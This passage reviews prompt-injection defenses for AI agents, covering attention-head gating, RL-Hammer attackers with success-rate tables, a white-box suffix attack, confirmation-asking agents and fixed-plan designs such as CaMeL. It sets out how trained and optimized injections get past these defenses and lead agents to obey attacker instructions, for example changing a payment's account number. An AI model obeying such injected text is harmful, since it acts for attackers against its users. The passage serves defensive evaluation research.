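The defense in *Heads of Security* (October 2026) limits how much attention the model pays to untrusted text. A language model has many attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every earlier token. The researchers add a gate to each head that multiplies its weights for untrusted tokens by a learned number between 0 and 1. They then rescale all the head's weights to sum to 1. Suppose a head would split its attention evenly between the user's request and an injection. If the gate multiplies the injection's weight by 0.1, the request gets 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the attention after rescaling.

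After training, some attention heads stop attending to untrusted text while others continue to, so the agent can still summarize a web page. The defense trains 46,080 parameters for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 349 million for SecAlign.

The researchers trained RL-Hammer attackers for the full 40 epochs, each with an easier second target. They tried every attacker on every version of the same base model. The last column shows the best result from any attacker, including one trained on GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-OSS-20B used medium reasoning effort unless the table lists a different setting.

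| Target | Own attacker, in training | Own attacker, in testing | Best attacker, in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, undefended | 93.7% | 95% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, SecAlign | 80.2% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, gates | 3.2% | 3% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, gates, low effort | 40.0% | 36% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | 98.1% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, SecAlign | 53.6% and 87.2% (two runs) | 82% | 82% |
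| Llama-3.3-70B, gates | 0.0% | 0% | 1% |

The attackers trained against the gates at medium effort and on Llama barely learned anything. On Llama, the attacker never beat the defended model in training but always beat the easy one, so it effectively trained only against the easy model. Its 0% success rate in testing is therefore weak evidence about the gates. The researchers also suspect that sparse reward hindered learning, because attackers trained on SecAlign did better against the gates than attackers trained against the gates themselves.

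At low effort, the attacker got enough successes to learn from and reached an ASR of 36% against the gates, well above the 10% that the paper emphasizes. The gates still helped, because SecAlign's ASR at low effort was 82%.

The researchers could easily give the attacker a better start at medium effort by taking the one trained on SecAlign and continuing its training against the gates. That attacker already succeeds against the gates in 10% of cases, often enough for GRPO to learn from. Yin and colleagues used a similar approach to move an attacker from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.6-Luna.

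Two training runs with different seeds against the Llama version of SecAlign ended with training success rates of 53.6% and 87.2%. The paper's standard errors, mostly about one percentage point or less, don't capture this variation between seeds. They come from five runs on the same 100 goals, which appear to test one trained attacker repeatedly rather than five attackers trained separately.

The same paper also shows how much an attack's failure can depend on the setup. RL-Hammer reached a 36% success rate against GPT-5.6-Luna on InjecAgent, but it never succeeded against that model in Yin and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn. InjecAgent is the easier benchmark, and the InjecAgent test used GPT-OSS-20B as the easy target instead of a small Llama model.

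Unlike the other two defenses, this one also faced a second adaptive attack. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol spend 50 rounds improving a white-box attack against the gates on GPT-OSS-20B. The attack optimizes a 120-token suffix for each case. On both AgentDojo and InjecAgent, it eventually succeeded in at least half of the 100 test cases, but it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

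Working injections therefore exist for at least half of these cases, and RL-Hammer scored low on InjecAgent partly because it failed to find them. Someone without the model's weights couldn't run this attack, so the gates may still offer useful protection in practice.

The gates had little effect on most utility tests, but they reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 33.7% to 18.3%. Some of the model's resistance to prompt injection on that benchmark may come from doing less overall.

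### Agents that ask before acting

AgentDojo assumes that an agent either carries out an instruction or doesn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't fit this assumption because it consistently asked for clarification before acting. Chen and colleagues suggest that training models to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions could be an effective defense.

How well this defense works depends on the user, whom AgentDojo doesn't simulate. If an agent asks about the attacker's payment in half of all cases and the user approves one such request in ten, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. A benchmark that counts every question as a failed attack would report 0%. It would also report low utility, because nobody answers the agent's legitimate questions. A proper test would need a training loop with a simulated user who sometimes says yes. The attacker could then learn to write injections that lead the agent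 to ask harmless-sounding questions.

Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. In one of their training examples, the agent asks the user whether to follow an injected instruction to create a directory. According to the reasoning written for that example, the question is a mistake because it presents the attacker's instruction as a legitimate request. Asking is safer than obeying, but an agent that recognizes an injection shouldn't need to ask the user to approve it.

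### Plans fixed in advance

Two designs, CaMeL and IPIGuard, have the agent commit to a plan of action before it reads any untrusted content. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the plan might be to read the inbox and write the summary. An instruction in one of the emails to forward a file can't add that step to the plan. Chen and colleagues discuss these designs but don't attack them.

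As long as the software enforces the plan, a low ASR for actions outside it doesn't depend on how good the attacker is. Every attempt earns zero reward, so more seeds or compute wouldn't help. A trained attacker would be more useful for testing what the plan still allows. If the plan is to read a bill and pay it, false text in the bill could change the account number unless another rule blocks the payment. *Heads of Security* also notes that CaMeL doesn't stop attacks that affect only the model's text, such as a biased summary. Tests of those attacks could start with PISmith's text benchmarks.

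Chen and colleagues object that fixed plans give up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. AgentDyn's tasks, for example, take 7.1 steps on average and require the agent to revise its plan as it reads tool outputs. Each task also includes at least one legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a request to enter a one-time password. An agent following a fixed plan that didn't include that step would fail the task even with no attacker present.
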